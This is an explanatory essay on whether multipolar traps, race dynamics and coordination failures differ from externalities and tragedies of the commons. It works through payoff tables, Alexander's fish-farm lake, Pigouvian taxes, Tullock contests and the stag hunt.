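# Whether coordination failures among many actors differ from externalities and tragedies of the commons

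## What do externality, tragedy of the commons and multipolar trap mean?

A collective action problem is a situation in which individually sensible choices leave a group worse off than it could be, as in overfishing, traffic jams and arms races. Economists have studied such problems for about a century and have several names for them, including *externality* and *tragedy of the commons*. Since 2014, people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence and about society at large have increasingly used other terms, such as *multipolar traps*, *race dynamics* and *coordination failures*. They often use these terms to explain how AI developers who would all prefer to be careful could together build something dangerous. Critics reply that economics already had words for these problems, while defenders of the newer terms think some of these failures work in a way that the older concepts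 do not describe.

### A game with two players

Both vocabularies use a little game theory, and one example covers most of it. Two neighbouring countries, Row and Column, each decide whether to cooperate by keeping a small army or defect by building a large one. Each cell lists Row's payoff first, then Column's, and higher numbers are better.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
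| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, and Column, whose payoffs are the same, also does better by defecting. Both build large armies and each ends up with 1. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

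The result is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. Here, a country that disarms alone drops from 1 to 0. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and this one is *Pareto-dominated*, which means that another feasible outcome is better for at least one actor and worse for none. Under mutual cooperation, each country would get 3 instead of 1. No other outcome in the table is Pareto-dominated, not even the lopsided 5, 0, because any change from it would leave the country that gets 5 worse off.

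### Harms that nobody pays for

An *externality* is an effect of one actor's choice on another's welfare for which the chooser neither pays nor is paid. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou compared an investment's return to the investor with its return to society as a whole. The two differ when someone serving a paying customer also helps or harms third parties without any payment between them. For example, rabbits from a landowner's game preserve overrun a neighbour's fields, and a lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll. Investors consider only their own return, so they invest too much in activities that harm others and too little in activities that help them. Pigou thought the state could correct this with taxes and subsidies. A *Pigouvian tax*, in today's usage, is a charge per unit of an activity equal to the harm that one more unit does to others.

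Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to how economists after Pigou had framed the problem. They asked how to restrain a factory whose smoke bothers its neighbours. Coase argued that restraining the factory also harms its owner, so the problem has "a reciprocal nature" and the question is which of the two harms to avoid. Often the parties can settle that themselves. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a paper mill upstream of a hotel. The hotel earns $5 million a year beside a clean river and $2 million beside a dirty one, while the mill earns $1 million. If the hotel owns the rights to the river, the mill cannot afford to compensate it for the $3 million it would lose to pollution, so the mill closes. If the mill owns the rights, the hotel can pay it $2 million to stop, which leaves both better off. The river ends up clean either way, and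 ownership affects only who gets the money. But when many mills pollute the water of many hotels, the cost of finding the other parties, bargaining with them and enforcing the deal can be prohibitive.

A group can trap itself only if the harm its members cause also falls on them. An externality doesn't require this. The landowner with the rabbits is doing well and has no wish to stop, and only the neighbour loses. In the classic case of a trap, the people causing the harm also suffer from it because they share a resource.

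A *tragedy of the commons* is the overuse of a shared resource that is open to all and that each use depletes or degrades. The economist H. Scott Gordon explained how this happens in fisheries in 1954. Boats keep joining an open fishery as long as the average catch covers the cost of a boat, so the fleet grows until the fishery yields no profit to anyone. A single owner would have stopped adding boats much sooner. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 with a story about herdsmen on a common pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly all of the gain, but all the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing, so each of them keeps adding animals.

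The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, pointed out that these numbers don't quite produce a tragedy, because if the whole loss were only 1, the group would break even. Dawes gave an example in which the group loses. Ten herdsmen each graze one 1,000-pound bull on a common pasture. If one of them adds an eleventh bull, the pasture supports only 9,900 pounds in total, or 900 per bull. He now has two bulls weighing 1,800 pounds together, a gain of 800, while the other nine herdsmen have lost 100 pounds each, or 900 in total. Each of the nine can make the same calculation about adding a bull.

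### From two players to many

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail to provide things that all their members want. Each member's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, and members benefit whether or not they contribute. They therefore tend to free-ride unless someone compels them to contribute or offers contributors a reward that others cannot get.

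Dawes calls the many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma a *social dilemma*. Each person gets more by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone gets more if all cooperate than if all defect. For example, during pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, the authorities asked residents to cycle or walk. Each resident was better off driving, because one car's exhaust is negligible and a cyclist still breathes everyone else's, but everyone was worse off if all drove than if all cycled.

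Dawes decided against defining the dilemma by the size of its externalities because that would require comparing one person's payoff with another's, such as a driver's convenience with the harm to a cyclist's lungs. His definition compares each person's situation only with what it would be under other choices. Still, he remarked that most of the economic writing he had come across on negative externalities was in fact about dilemmas.

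The economist Thomas Schelling instead built his analysis on externalities. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), he wrote that an externality is present when "you care about my choice or my choice affects yours". The second condition makes this much broader than Pigou's definition. It covers two people who meet on a path and may not care which side they pass on, because each needs to know what the other will do. The prisoner's dilemma is then a case in which defecting harms the other person more than it benefits the chooser. In the arms game, when a country switches from cooperating to defecting, it gains 2 or 1 and its neighbour loses 3 or 4, depending on what the neighbour does.

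Schelling found that with many players, it also matters how large the smallest group is whose members would gain by cooperating even if everyone else defected. In the two-country game, that group is both countries. For a lighthouse, it may be just enough shipowners to make each one's share of the cost small, and they can profit from building it even while they resent the free riders. But if enough ships outside a whaling agreement hunt without limit, whalers who restrain themselves cannot gain by it, however many of them there are.

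A commons does not have to end in ruin. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which villagers and farmers had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations, sometimes centuries, without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an old rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The users decided who had access and how much each could take, watched one another, and punished offenders lightly at first and then more heavily. Hardin's story describes an unmanaged commons, where the herdsmen had no such rules.

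The subject already had many names before the newer terms appeared. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) note that "social dilemma" is used mainly in social psychology and sociology, while political scientists and economists use other terms for the same tension between what is rational for each actor and what is best for all.

### Multipolar traps and race dynamics

In international relations, "multipolar" describes a world with several great powers and no dominant one. The phrase "multipolar trap" comes from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god whom the Bible associates with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" uses the name for whatever destroys people in modern civilisation. Alexander uses it for the force that keeps a system going when everyone inside hates it. He portrayed the system as an agent so that readers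 would notice how little it resembles one, since nobody controls it or wants what it produces.

The essay opens with an imaginary country whose citizens give themselves electric shocks because each fears punishment by the rest. Ten examples from closer to home follow, and they are a mixed bag:

- the prisoner's dilemma itself;
- an auction in which bidders end up paying $10 for a one-dollar bill;
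- fish farms that pollute the lake they share;
- rats on an island that breed up to the limit of the food supply;
- sweatshop owners who cannot raise wages without going bankrupt;
- families who need two incomes to outbid each other for houses near good schools;
- the spread of farming at the expense of hunting and gathering;
- arms races;
- cancer;
- governments that cut taxes and regulations to attract business.

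Alexander adds four cases in which competition is milder and the system only wastes resources: higher education, scientific publishing, corporate subsidies and the US Congress.

Alexander repeats throughout his examples that the solution is easy from a "god's-eye-view" but that nobody within the system can carry it out. This describes a Pareto-dominated equilibrium. His two summaries of what the cases have in common are more specific. The first, which comes at the end of the ten examples, is that once one competitor finds an advantage in giving up something they all value, the others "must also sacrifice that value or be outcompeted" and replaced. The second is better known, and LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, uses it to define Moloch. In a competition to maximise some X, the competitors find that they can get more of it by throwing "some other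 value under the bus". Those who do so flourish, and those who refuse die out. In the end everyone has the same relative standing as before but is worse off in absolute terms.

The summaries fit some of the examples much better than others. They fit the sweatshops, and they fit the rats exactly, because the sects that give up art for foraging outbreed those that do not, until no rat makes art. But nobody dies out or gets replaced in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, which is first on the list, and the citizens of the electric-shock country are not competing for anything. Alexander's refrain covers every case, while the summaries add a mechanism, elimination by competition, that only some of the cases have. Readers who take the refrain as the definition will see the multipolar trap as an old idea under a new name, but those who start from the summaries may well think it is something new.

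Alexander was alarmed because he thought new technology tends to weaken three of the four things that now restrain the traps. Those three are spare resources, physical limits, and the fact that firms and politicians win partly by giving people what they want. A plantation that can buy picking robots, for example, no longer has to offer conditions that its workers will accept. The fourth restraint is coordination, by which Alexander meant agreements with some means of enforcing them. This argument helps explain the essay's following among people who worry about AI. The researchers El and Zou have since taken the name Moloch from Alexander for a paper on competing AI agents, as *Moloch's bargain*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, recounts.

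*Race dynamics*, a looser term, means pressure on rival developers to trade safety for speed because each fears being overtaken. The arms table can model such a race if two AI companies replace the two countries and "cooperate" means taking the time to test a system properly. Whether it is the right model depends on the payoffs, which the term "race dynamics" does not specify.

### Two senses of coordination failure

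Much of the argument over these terms comes from people using one phrase in two ways. In a version of the arms game with one number changed, a country that arms against a disarmed neighbour gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because conquest has become expensive.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a country that disarms alone still falls from 1 to 0. But mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium too, because a country that arms alone falls from 3 to 2. If the two are stuck at 1 each, either would gladly disarm if it could count on the other to do the same, so temptation isn't what keeps them armed.

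In the strict sense, a coordination failure occurs when a group is at one equilibrium although another would be better for everyone. Macroeconomists studied the idea carefully when they tried to explain recessions in which each firm produces little because the others do. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, separated two ingredients. V(eᵢ, e) is the payoff to a player who puts in effort eᵢ while everyone else puts in e.

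- There is a *spillover* if V changes when e changes, so that other people's effort alters my payoff. This is the externality.
- There is *strategic complementarity* if a rise in e makes extra effort of my own more worthwhile. In general terms, the more others choose an action, the more it pays to choose it too.

Spillovers are enough to make an equilibrium inefficient. Cooper and John proved that their model can have several equilibria only if complementarity is strong enough that, somewhere along the range, a player's best effort rises at least one for one with everybody else's. When there are several equilibria and the spillover is always positive or always negative, all players rank the equilibria in the same order, and an economy can be in a poor one while a better one exists. Cooper and John reserved the term "coordination failure" for this situation. Even the best equilibrium in their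 model falls short of what the players could achieve under a binding agreement, so an economy can have both a coordination failure and the inefficiency caused by spillovers.

In the *broad* sense, which Alexander uses, a coordination failure is any collective action problem, including the original arms game. Strict coordination failures differ from the others in what it takes to escape them. Schelling divided inefficient equilibria along this line. In some cases, the better arrangement is "self-enforcing once arrived at", and people need only come to expect it. Other cases, including the prisoner's dilemma, require coercion, an enforceable contract or something similar, because each person would still gain by slipping back. Alexander says that coordination consists of agreements plus enforcement, but a strict coordination failure does not need enforcement once people have made the switch.

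Alexander's examples include both sorts. According to the essay, scientists who stick with unreliable statistical methods would switch if everyone else did. But a country that halves its army along with all the others may still be tempted to rebuild it.

It is not always obvious from a group's behavior which sort of problem it faces. Schelling's paper begins with professional hockey players who went without helmets even after one of them, Teddy Green, had suffered a terrible head injury. One player told *Newsweek* that they would all wear helmets if the league required it, and that nobody would mind. The players gave several reasons for not wearing them. Many believed that a helmet made them play worse. If that was the real obstacle, each would gain by taking his off whatever the others did, and the league would have to keep enforcing its rule. Others feared ridicule. If that was the real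 obstacle, requiring helmets for a single season might have been enough, because nobody laughs at a helmet when everyone is wearing one.

### Three positions

Some writers treat the newer terms as synonyms for the old. Second Renaissance's online glossary entry *Multipolar trap* describes a multipolar trap as "seemingly identical" to a collective action problem, except perhaps that it involves many parties, whereas the textbook prisoner's dilemma involves two.

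A second position is that multipolar traps are a special kind of externality problem. Every trap involves externalities, but most externalities, like Pigou's rabbits, don't trap anyone. On this view, traps differ from other externalities because the actors all harm one another and any actor who holds back ends up worse off. A separate name could then be useful, as "tragedy of the commons" is, for labeling one kind of externality problem.

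The remaining position is that at least some of the newer terms name something the old concepts do not capture. Its defenders offer several examples. A group stuck at the worse of two equilibria seems to need shared expectations more than a tax. Competition can eliminate players, whereas the standard models mostly describe the choices of a fixed set of players. And several AI systems might each do exactly what their owners want and still produce a disaster together. Pigou's work gives the competition example some support. He refused to count the losses of producers driven out of business by a better method as a social cost, because customers gain at least as much from the lower prices. If being ruined by a rival is not an externality, a theory of externalities may explain little about a process that works by eliminating competitors.

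Whether the third position is defensible depends largely on how broadly "externality" is defined. Schelling's definition includes any case in which my choice affects yours. That covers almost every interaction between people, so the third position seems untenable under it. The position might be defensible under a narrower definition.

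## Can every multipolar trap be described as an externality?

Every multipolar trap can be described as an externality in Schelling's broad sense of the word, and the proof takes only a few lines. But a result this easy to prove may not be very informative, and many economists have used "externality" more narrowly.

### Why a trap needs interdependence

Suppose each actor's payoff depends only on its own choice. In a Nash equilibrium, every actor has then made its best choice, and no change in the others' choices could raise its payoff. No other outcome can therefore Pareto-dominate the equilibrium. So if an equilibrium is Pareto-dominated, some actors' choices must affect others' payoffs.

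A slightly longer argument shows where the gains from escaping come from. Take an actor who would gain if the group moved from the equilibrium to a better outcome. Let x\* be this actor's choice in the equilibrium and y\* the choices of everyone else, and let x and y be the corresponding choices in the better outcome. If u is the actor's payoff, then

u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) < u(x, y).

The first step holds because x\* is the actor's best response to y\*, and the second because the actor does better in the better outcome. The actor makes the same choice, x, at both ends of the line, and only the others' choices differ. So anyone who gains when a group escapes gains because other members changed their choices. In the arms game, Row gets 0 if it disarms alone and 3 if Column disarms too. These payoffs are the same in the version with two equilibria, so the argument covers strict coordination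 failures as well as social dilemmas.

The proof assumes that actors don't limit one another's options. The conclusion still holds if they do, because limiting an actor's options is a way of affecting it, as when one boat takes the last fish.

Not every externality is a multipolar trap. In poker, every chip one player wins is lost by another, so each player's play affects the others. Yet if the players care only about chips, no change in the outcome can make one player better off without making another worse off.

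### The fish farms

The polluted lake is the example on Alexander's list that best suits the critics. It first appeared in a critique of libertarianism that he wrote around 2012 and reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2017, now titled *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*. A thousand competing companies each run one fish farm on the same lake. In clean water, a farm earns $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly profit, including its own, by $1. If all thousand pollute, no farm makes a profit. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

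Then a farmer called Steve disconnects his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so his earnings rise by $299 to $999. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, or $999 in total. Alexander's figures are correct. In general, when k farms have no filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − k dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − k dollars.

| Farms without a filter | Profit without a filter | Profit with a filter | Total for the lake |
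|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 999 | $1 | −$299 | $700 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

A farm gains $299 by disconnecting whatever the others do, which makes this a social dilemma in Dawes's sense. Each disconnection costs the farms as a group $700. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even those farms earn less than they would have if everyone had kept filtering.

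Pigou's remedy works well here. A tax of $999 a month on each unfiltered farm equals the harm its waste does to the others. A farmer who disconnects his filter now gains $299 and pays $999, leaving him $700 worse off, which equals the farms' combined loss from his decision. Any tax above $299 would keep the filters running, and nobody would pay it. The full $999 matters when filter costs differ between farms. A $300 tax would be too low to make a $600 filter worthwhile for a farm, even though the filter would prevent $1,000 of total damage. A farm whose filter costs $1,200 should go without, since the filter costs more than the damage it prevents, and the $999 tax would still make that the cheaper choice.

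In Alexander's story, Steve first tries a voluntary pact to filter, which everyone signs except a farmer called Mike, who then earns $999 while the signatories earn $699. Steve then declares himself King of the Lake and threatens anyone who doesn't filter. Dividing the lake into private parcels doesn't help either, because the waste drifts across the boundaries. A binding pact has better prospects than the story suggests. If m farms filter and the rest do not, each filtering farm earns m − 300 dollars, so a group of 301 or more is better off than if nobody filtered. But at 301 members, each signatory earns $1 and each free rider earns $301, so every farm would rather leave the filtering to others.

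The textbook theory handles all of this without new concepts. Yet in the FAQ, Alexander puts the lake in a chapter on "coordination problems" and covers externalities in a separate chapter, defining them as accidental effects of a trade on people not involved in it. One of his examples is a widget factory that fills the air with carcinogens. Physically, the factory and the fish farms are doing much the same thing. The factory harms bystanders while the fish farms harm one another, but nobody pays for the harm in either case.

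### Narrower definitions

Economists have never agreed on exactly what an externality is. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, complained that rigorous definitions were "not readily available", and Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, still could not find a clear general one. The word dates only from 1957, according to Medema (2020), in *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?*, a history of the idea. For more than thirty years after Pigou's book, economists who mentioned such effects mostly did so to assume them away. Several later definitions would exclude some multipolar traps.

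In 1973, James Meade defined an external diseconomy, his term for a harmful externality, as an event that does "appreciable damage" to people who did not fully consent to the decision behind it. The other fish farmers didn't consent to Steve's decision, but each of them lost only $1 out of $700, which is hardly appreciable. In traps with many members, a single act often does no one much harm, so Meade's definition covers such traps only if one adds the acts together.

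Arrow saw an externality as a missing market. *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) traces this idea to the general theory of competitive markets. In that theory, an equilibrium is efficient if there is a market for everything that affects anyone's welfare, and a harm without a price breaks that condition. Arrow imagined creating the missing markets. On the lake, Steve would sell the service of running his filter to the other 999 farms. He wants at least $299 for it, and it is worth $1 to each of them. At 30 cents each, he would collect $299.70, and everyone would be better off than if he disconnected. The difficulty is that a farm gets the cleaner water even if it refuses to pay.

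On this definition, the same physical effect can be an externality in one place and not in another. Meade's best-known example, from 1952, was an apple grower whose blossoms feed a neighbour's bees while the bees pollinate the trees, with no payment in either direction. But American growers do pay for pollination, as Lemieux (2021) points out in *The Threat of Externalities*. A market in bees developed after the First World War, and in the Pacific Northwest a colony rents for about $145 a season. Where growers rent bees, pollination is not an externality in Arrow's sense, although it still is in the broad sense.

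In a standard reference work that Lemieux quotes, Jean-Jacques Laffont similarly defines an externality as an indirect effect of consumption or production, meaning one that does not work through the price system. This definition fits the lake, but it fits Alexander's electric-shock country awkwardly, because punishing people is neither consumption nor production in the ordinary sense.

Other economists, including Ezra Mishan, William Baumol and Wallace Oates, wanted to reserve the word "externality" for unintended side effects. Berta explains that without this restriction, the word could become just another term for people affecting one another. But the restriction would exclude arms races, which are among the most familiar examples of a trap. A country with a large army often wants its neighbour to feel threatened, whereas Steve doesn't care whether his waste hurts anyone.

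Buchanan and Stubblebine instead kept a broad class of externalities and marked off those that matter for efficiency. An externality is *Pareto-relevant* if people could change the activity in a way that helps the affected party without hurting the one who acts. In Lemieux's example, your neighbour's chimney smoke doesn't bother you, so there is nothing to bargain about. Every trap contains a Pareto-relevant externality, or several that people would have to change together. But this is nearly true by definition, because a trap is a situation that people could change to benefit someone without hurting anyone.

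It is harder to say what "could" means. Buchanan objected to calling an existing arrangement imperfect by comparison with one that nobody can attain. In 1979 Carl Dahlman went further, arguing that the costs of making a deal are as real as the costs of transport. In his argument, which Lemieux reports with approval, if people have not struck a bargain, then striking one must cost at least one of them more than it is worth, so the externality is already optimal.

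Applied to the lake, Dahlman's argument would imply that there is no trap. Alexander says that nobody inside the system can bring about the better outcome, and Dahlman could take that as a reason not to call it feasible. But the cost of an agreement depends on what institutions exist, and institutions can change. In the FAQ, Alexander contrasts the northern cod fishery off Canada, which collapsed, with fisheries that have done much better under government quotas. If a quota can save a fishery for less than the fishery is worth, then having no quota was not optimal. We can't tell from the definition of an externality whether a particular government would do better than the status quo, because that depends on the government.

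### Beyond the market

In *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities*, the philosopher Vaughn Baltzly (2024) argues that people now use the word "externality" far too freely. One example is Jonathan Gruber's textbook definition, under which an externality occurs whenever one party's actions make another better or worse off and the first party neither bears the cost nor receives the benefit. By that definition, anything you do that I dislike is an externality. Baltzly would limit the term to the effects of voluntary economic exchange on people outside the exchange.

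Baltzly worries that the label invites economic remedies for things that neighbours should sort out by talking. His own neighbour, whom he calls Rhonda, plays music by her pool. He imagines an app that lets him demand $8 an hour for putting up with *The Phantom of the Opera*. Rhonda tells the app that the music is worth $12 an hour to her, and it charges her $10 and pays it to him, so each of them comes out $2 an hour ahead. But Baltzly thinks that if people settled everything this way, their neighbours would become merely potential business partners.

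This objection is to how people use the concept. Loud music keeps someone awake whether it comes from a neighbour or a nightclub, and one can call both externalities without wanting to tax both. Baltzly mentions a reviewer who suggested that the idea might even make people more considerate, but he doubts that it would on balance.

Baltzly's definition has the odd consequence that a group that never starts to cooperate is not suffering from an externality. In another of his examples, a village of a hundred households has a mosquito problem, and a pilot offers to spray all summer for $10,000. If sixty households pay, the other forty benefit from a deal they had no part in, which is a positive externality. If every household pays $100, there are no outsiders and so no externality. If each household waits for the others and nobody hires the pilot, the village has a plain case of Olson's free-rider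 problem, but there is still no externality, because there has been no exchange and so there are no outsiders to it. Baltzly would call this a failure to provide a public good, meaning one that people can enjoy without paying and without leaving less for others, and he insists that this is a different problem.

*Social Externalities and Economic Analysis* (Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney, 2020) proposes widening the concept of an externality to cover any influence on a third party when no economic, social or psychological mechanism aligns private benefit with social benefit at the margin. Its examples include how parents treat their children and how managers sow discord in an office. It also points out that Pigou's own examples ranged widely and included a loan that allows a foreign government to fight a war it could not otherwise have afforded.

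These mechanisms include prices, altruism, moral norms, mutual monitoring, joint decision-making and mergers. If fish farmers run their filters because they would be ashamed not to, then on this view the lake has no externality, although any one of them could still pollute everyone's water. This is useful for thinking about traps because it separates the fact that people affect one another from the failure of whatever might have restrained them. It fits the multipolar trap better than the other definitions do, but it does so by including every failure, whatever its cause.

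The table shows how some of these definitions apply to the lake, an arms race, and a shop that loses customers to a cheaper rival.

| What makes an effect an externality | Fish farms | Arms race | Cheaper rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any effect on another's welfare | yes | yes | yes |
| The affected party did not consent (Meade) | yes, taken together | yes | yes |
| No market for the effect (Arrow) | yes | yes | no |
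| An unpriced side effect that nobody intended (Mishan, Baumol and Oates) | yes | no | no |
| An effect of exchange on outsiders (Baltzly) | yes | unclear | yes |
| No mechanism aligns private and social benefit (Fleurbaey and colleagues) | yes | yes | no, if markets are competitive |

### Harm that works through prices

The shop's loss is a *pecuniary externality*, an effect that reaches people through a change in prices. In 1931, Jacob Viner distinguished these from "technological" effects such as smoke, which reach people directly. Lemieux writes that after a long debate in the 1930s, economists generally accepted that pecuniary effects should not count as true externalities.

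Pigou's reasoning about ruined producers applies here too, because when a price changes, one side gains what the other loses. Suppose a new bakery drives the price of a loaf from $4 down to $3. An established baker who sells 100 loaves a day loses $100 a day, and the customers who buy those loaves save the same amount. The baker has a grievance, but reversing the change would create no net gain for him and his customers to share.

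This allows for a much stronger theorem than the short proof above, which applies only where people have no effect on one another at all, and that is almost never the case. According to Medema, Tibor Scitovsky stated in 1954 that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if people affect one another only through the market. Buyers and sellers in such an economy depend on one another for nearly everything, yet they are not in a trap.

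In some of Alexander's examples, the harm does come through prices. The sweatshop owner's competitors harm him only by selling at lower prices, which benefits their customers. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, questions whether such owners care much about wages. If they don't, low pay reflects their preferences and they are not trapped. If they do, they might all prefer an industry with higher wages, but their customers would pay more for shirts. The owners would then be trapped as a group, but the situation may not be a trap once their customers are counted too. Similarly, two shops in a price war are in a perfect prisoner's dilemma if only their own interests are counted, but most people don't want to help them escape it.

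Excluding every price effect would go too far, however. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, price changes can leave room for improvements that would benefit everyone. In a fire sale, for example, one bank sells assets in a hurry to pay its debts, which pushes down the assets' price and forces other banks that borrowed against similar assets to sell too. They might all do better by selling slowly, but no bank wants to be the last to sell. This is a trap even though all the damage comes through prices.

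### Competing for rank and prizes

The families who need two incomes to afford a house near a good school also push up prices, which benefits the sellers. The economist Robert Frank argued that such competition causes a further loss, which he called a *positional externality*. When people care about their rank, anyone who moves up pushes somebody else down. A "good" school is usually one that is better than most others, so only some families can have one. If every family works longer hours to bid more, most children end up in the same schools as before, and their parents have less time at home.

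Frank asked people to choose between a 3,000-square-foot house while others had 2,000 square feet and a 4,000-square-foot house while others had 6,000. Most preferred the smaller house that was bigger than everyone else's. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday while others had six than two weeks while others had one. If people care more about rank in housing than in leisure, they will work too much and spend too much of what they earn on houses. Economists had long known about the general idea. Medema notes that Pigou's examples already included "Veblen effects", named after the economist who wrote about conspicuous consumption, and that Scitovsky thought these important even though he dismissed most other externalities as rare.

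Gordon Tullock's contest model, published in 1980, gives a formula for how much competitors waste on a fixed prize. Each of n rivals spends money to win a prize worth V, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one rival spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected profit is

Vx/(x + Y) − x.

It keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If all n rivals are alike, Y = (n − 1)x, so each spends (n − 1)V/n² and together they spend (n − 1)V/n.

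Two rivals competing for a $100 prize spend $25 each. Ten rivals spend $9 each, or $90 in total, leaving each an expected profit of $1. If all ten had spent one cent instead, each would have had the same one-in-ten chance of winning and an expected profit of $9.99. As the number of rivals grows, total spending approaches the value of the prize.

The externality is that when one rival spends more to raise its chance of winning, the others' combined chance falls by the same amount. At the equilibrium, an extra dollar of spending brings the spender one dollar in expected winnings and takes one dollar from the rest, so the group as a whole loses the dollar spent. The model fits lobbying for a licence or writing proposals for a fixed pot of grant money, and the dollar auction on Alexander's list is closely related. Pigou had already described the basic problem. Fleurbaey and colleagues quote him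 on advertising that only moves customers from one seller to another, and on resources spent haggling over a price, which can bring a private return but not a social one.

The waste in Tullock's model comes partly from the assumption that the spending does nothing except affect who wins. Companies racing for a patent also produce research, and some of it is useful whoever wins. In that case the rivals may spend too much or too little, depending on what the spending produces.

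### The commons is a smaller class

The idea of a tragedy of the commons is older than Pigou. In a lecture published in 1833, which Fleurbaey and colleagues quote, William Forster Lloyd imagined two people with a common purse. Each bears only half of what he spends, so he parts with a guinea as readily as he would with half a guinea of his own. In the lake example, Steve bears only one thousandth of the damage from his waste, or $1 of $1,000.

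Later economists attributed the problem to the lack of an owner. Viner wrote in 1932 that people overuse grazing land, hunting grounds and fisheries because nobody charges them rent. Frank Knight had made a similar argument in 1924 about a good but narrow road, which drivers overuse while a wide but poor road between the same towns has room to spare. Medema explains that, in Knight's argument, a private owner of the good road would charge a toll, which would have the same effect as Pigou's tax.

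Only a few of Alexander's ten examples clearly involve an open resource that runs down with use. The fish farms use up the lake's clean water, and the rats use up their island's food. Cancer cells arguably fit too, since they live off the body's common supply. But two countries in an arms race do not draw on any shared stock. Saying that they deplete their "security" would make "resource" mean little more than "something people want". Bidders in a dollar auction compete for a bill that only one of them will get, and the citizens of the electric-shock country are not using anything up. Scientists who cling to poor statistical methods, one of his milder cases, do not reduce the number of methods available to their colleagues.

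The narrower term is more informative, because someone who learns that a problem is a commons knows to ask how large the resource is, how fast it recovers and whether anyone can control access. Nintil proposes splitting the rats' island into private plots, so that some rats can limit their own numbers without others eating the food they save. This would work if the rats respected each other's plots. Private plots are not a plausible remedy for an arms race, and they fail even on the lake, because fences do not stop waste from spreading between plots.

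### The same externality with and without a trap

The critics are right that every multipolar trap involves externalities in the broad sense. But whether there is a trap also depends on what it would cost each actor to stop causing the externality. On the lake, an unfiltered farm does $999 of harm to the others however much a filter costs. If filters cost 50 cents a month, every farm would install one, because doing so would save it $1. If they cost $1,200, no farm would install one, and the farms would be right not to, since with filters they would all lose $200 a month instead of breaking even. The farms are in a trap only if a filter costs between $1 and $1,000 a month.

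The presence of an externality also doesn't show how hard it would be to get out of the trap. Suppose restaurants paid each farm an extra $400 a month, but only if all thousand farms filtered. Each farm would then earn $1,100 with everyone filtering, and no farm would want to disconnect its filter because its earnings would drop to $999. But if no farm had a filter, the first to install one would still lose $299. This lake could therefore stay polluted for as long as Alexander's, and the short proof covers both. In Alexander's lake, an authority would have to keep enforcing the use of filters, while here it could stop once every farm was running one.

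## When is a bad outcome a coordination failure rather than a social dilemma?

A bad outcome is a coordination failure in the strict sense, rather than a social dilemma, if the last member would switch to the better arrangement once everyone else had. Alexander's lake is a social dilemma, while the farms that could earn the restaurants' bonus but stay in dirty water have a coordination failure.

Definitions of "social dilemma" vary. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, counts both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a game with two equilibria, because in both, individual incentives can discourage cooperation that would be better for everyone. Dawes's narrower definition excludes the stag hunt because it applies only when the harmful choice leaves the individual better off whatever the others do.

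### The stag hunt

The stag hunt is based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters each decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to wait for a stag or chase a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each. Catching a hare takes only one hunter and is always worth 3. A hunter who waits for a stag alone gets 0.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
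| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who leaves a joint stag hunt for a hare drops from 4 to 3, and one who waits for a stag while the other hunts hares gets 0 instead of 3. So both hunting stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. Neither can gain at the other's expense, since a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. A hunter chases hares only because he doubts that the other will turn up. If he thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, waiting for the stag is worth 4p on average, which beats a hare only if p is above 3/4. The threshold is much higher for larger groups. If the hunt takes ten people who each turn up independently with the same probability, that probability must be about 97% before joining is worthwhile.

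Suppose that both are chasing hares and Column switches to stag. Row still gets 3, so Column was not harming Row by chasing hares. A Pigouvian tax equal to the harm from hare hunting at this equilibrium would therefore be zero and would correct nothing. In the original arms game, by contrast, a country that disarms at the bad equilibrium raises its neighbour's payoff from 1 to 5, so the tax on a large army would be 4, which is more than the 1 that the country gains by keeping it.

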